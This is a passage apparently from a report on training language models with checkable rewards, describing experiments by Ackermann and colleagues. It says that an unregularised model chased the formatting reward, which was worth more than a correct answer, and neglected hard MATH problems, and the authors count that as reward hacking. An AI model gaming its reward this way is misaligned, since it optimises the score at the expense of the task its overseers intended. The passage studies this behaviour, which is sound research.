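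The penalty probably harmed the smaller model by slowing training or changing its course, rather than by changing the optimum. If the model initially solves a problem 3% of the time, always solving it incurs a penalty of only 0.18 at the $\beta$ of 0.05 used here, while a correct answer earned up to 2 points. Ackermann and colleagues didn't tune $\beta$ for this task, so a smaller value might have done less harm.

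Checkable rewards still leave some room for exploitation. In the GSM8K experiment, the program also awarded up to 3 points for formatting, more than for a correct answer, and the model without regularisation focused too much on format. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the accuracy of the model without regularisation fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the most difficult fifth between steps 250 and 1,000, while it rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest fifth. With gradient regularisation, accuracy rose on both fifths. Ackermann and colleagues count the neglect of hard problems as reward hacking, but it can happen without any scoring error, because a policy can raise its average reward by becoming more reliable on problems it already solves.
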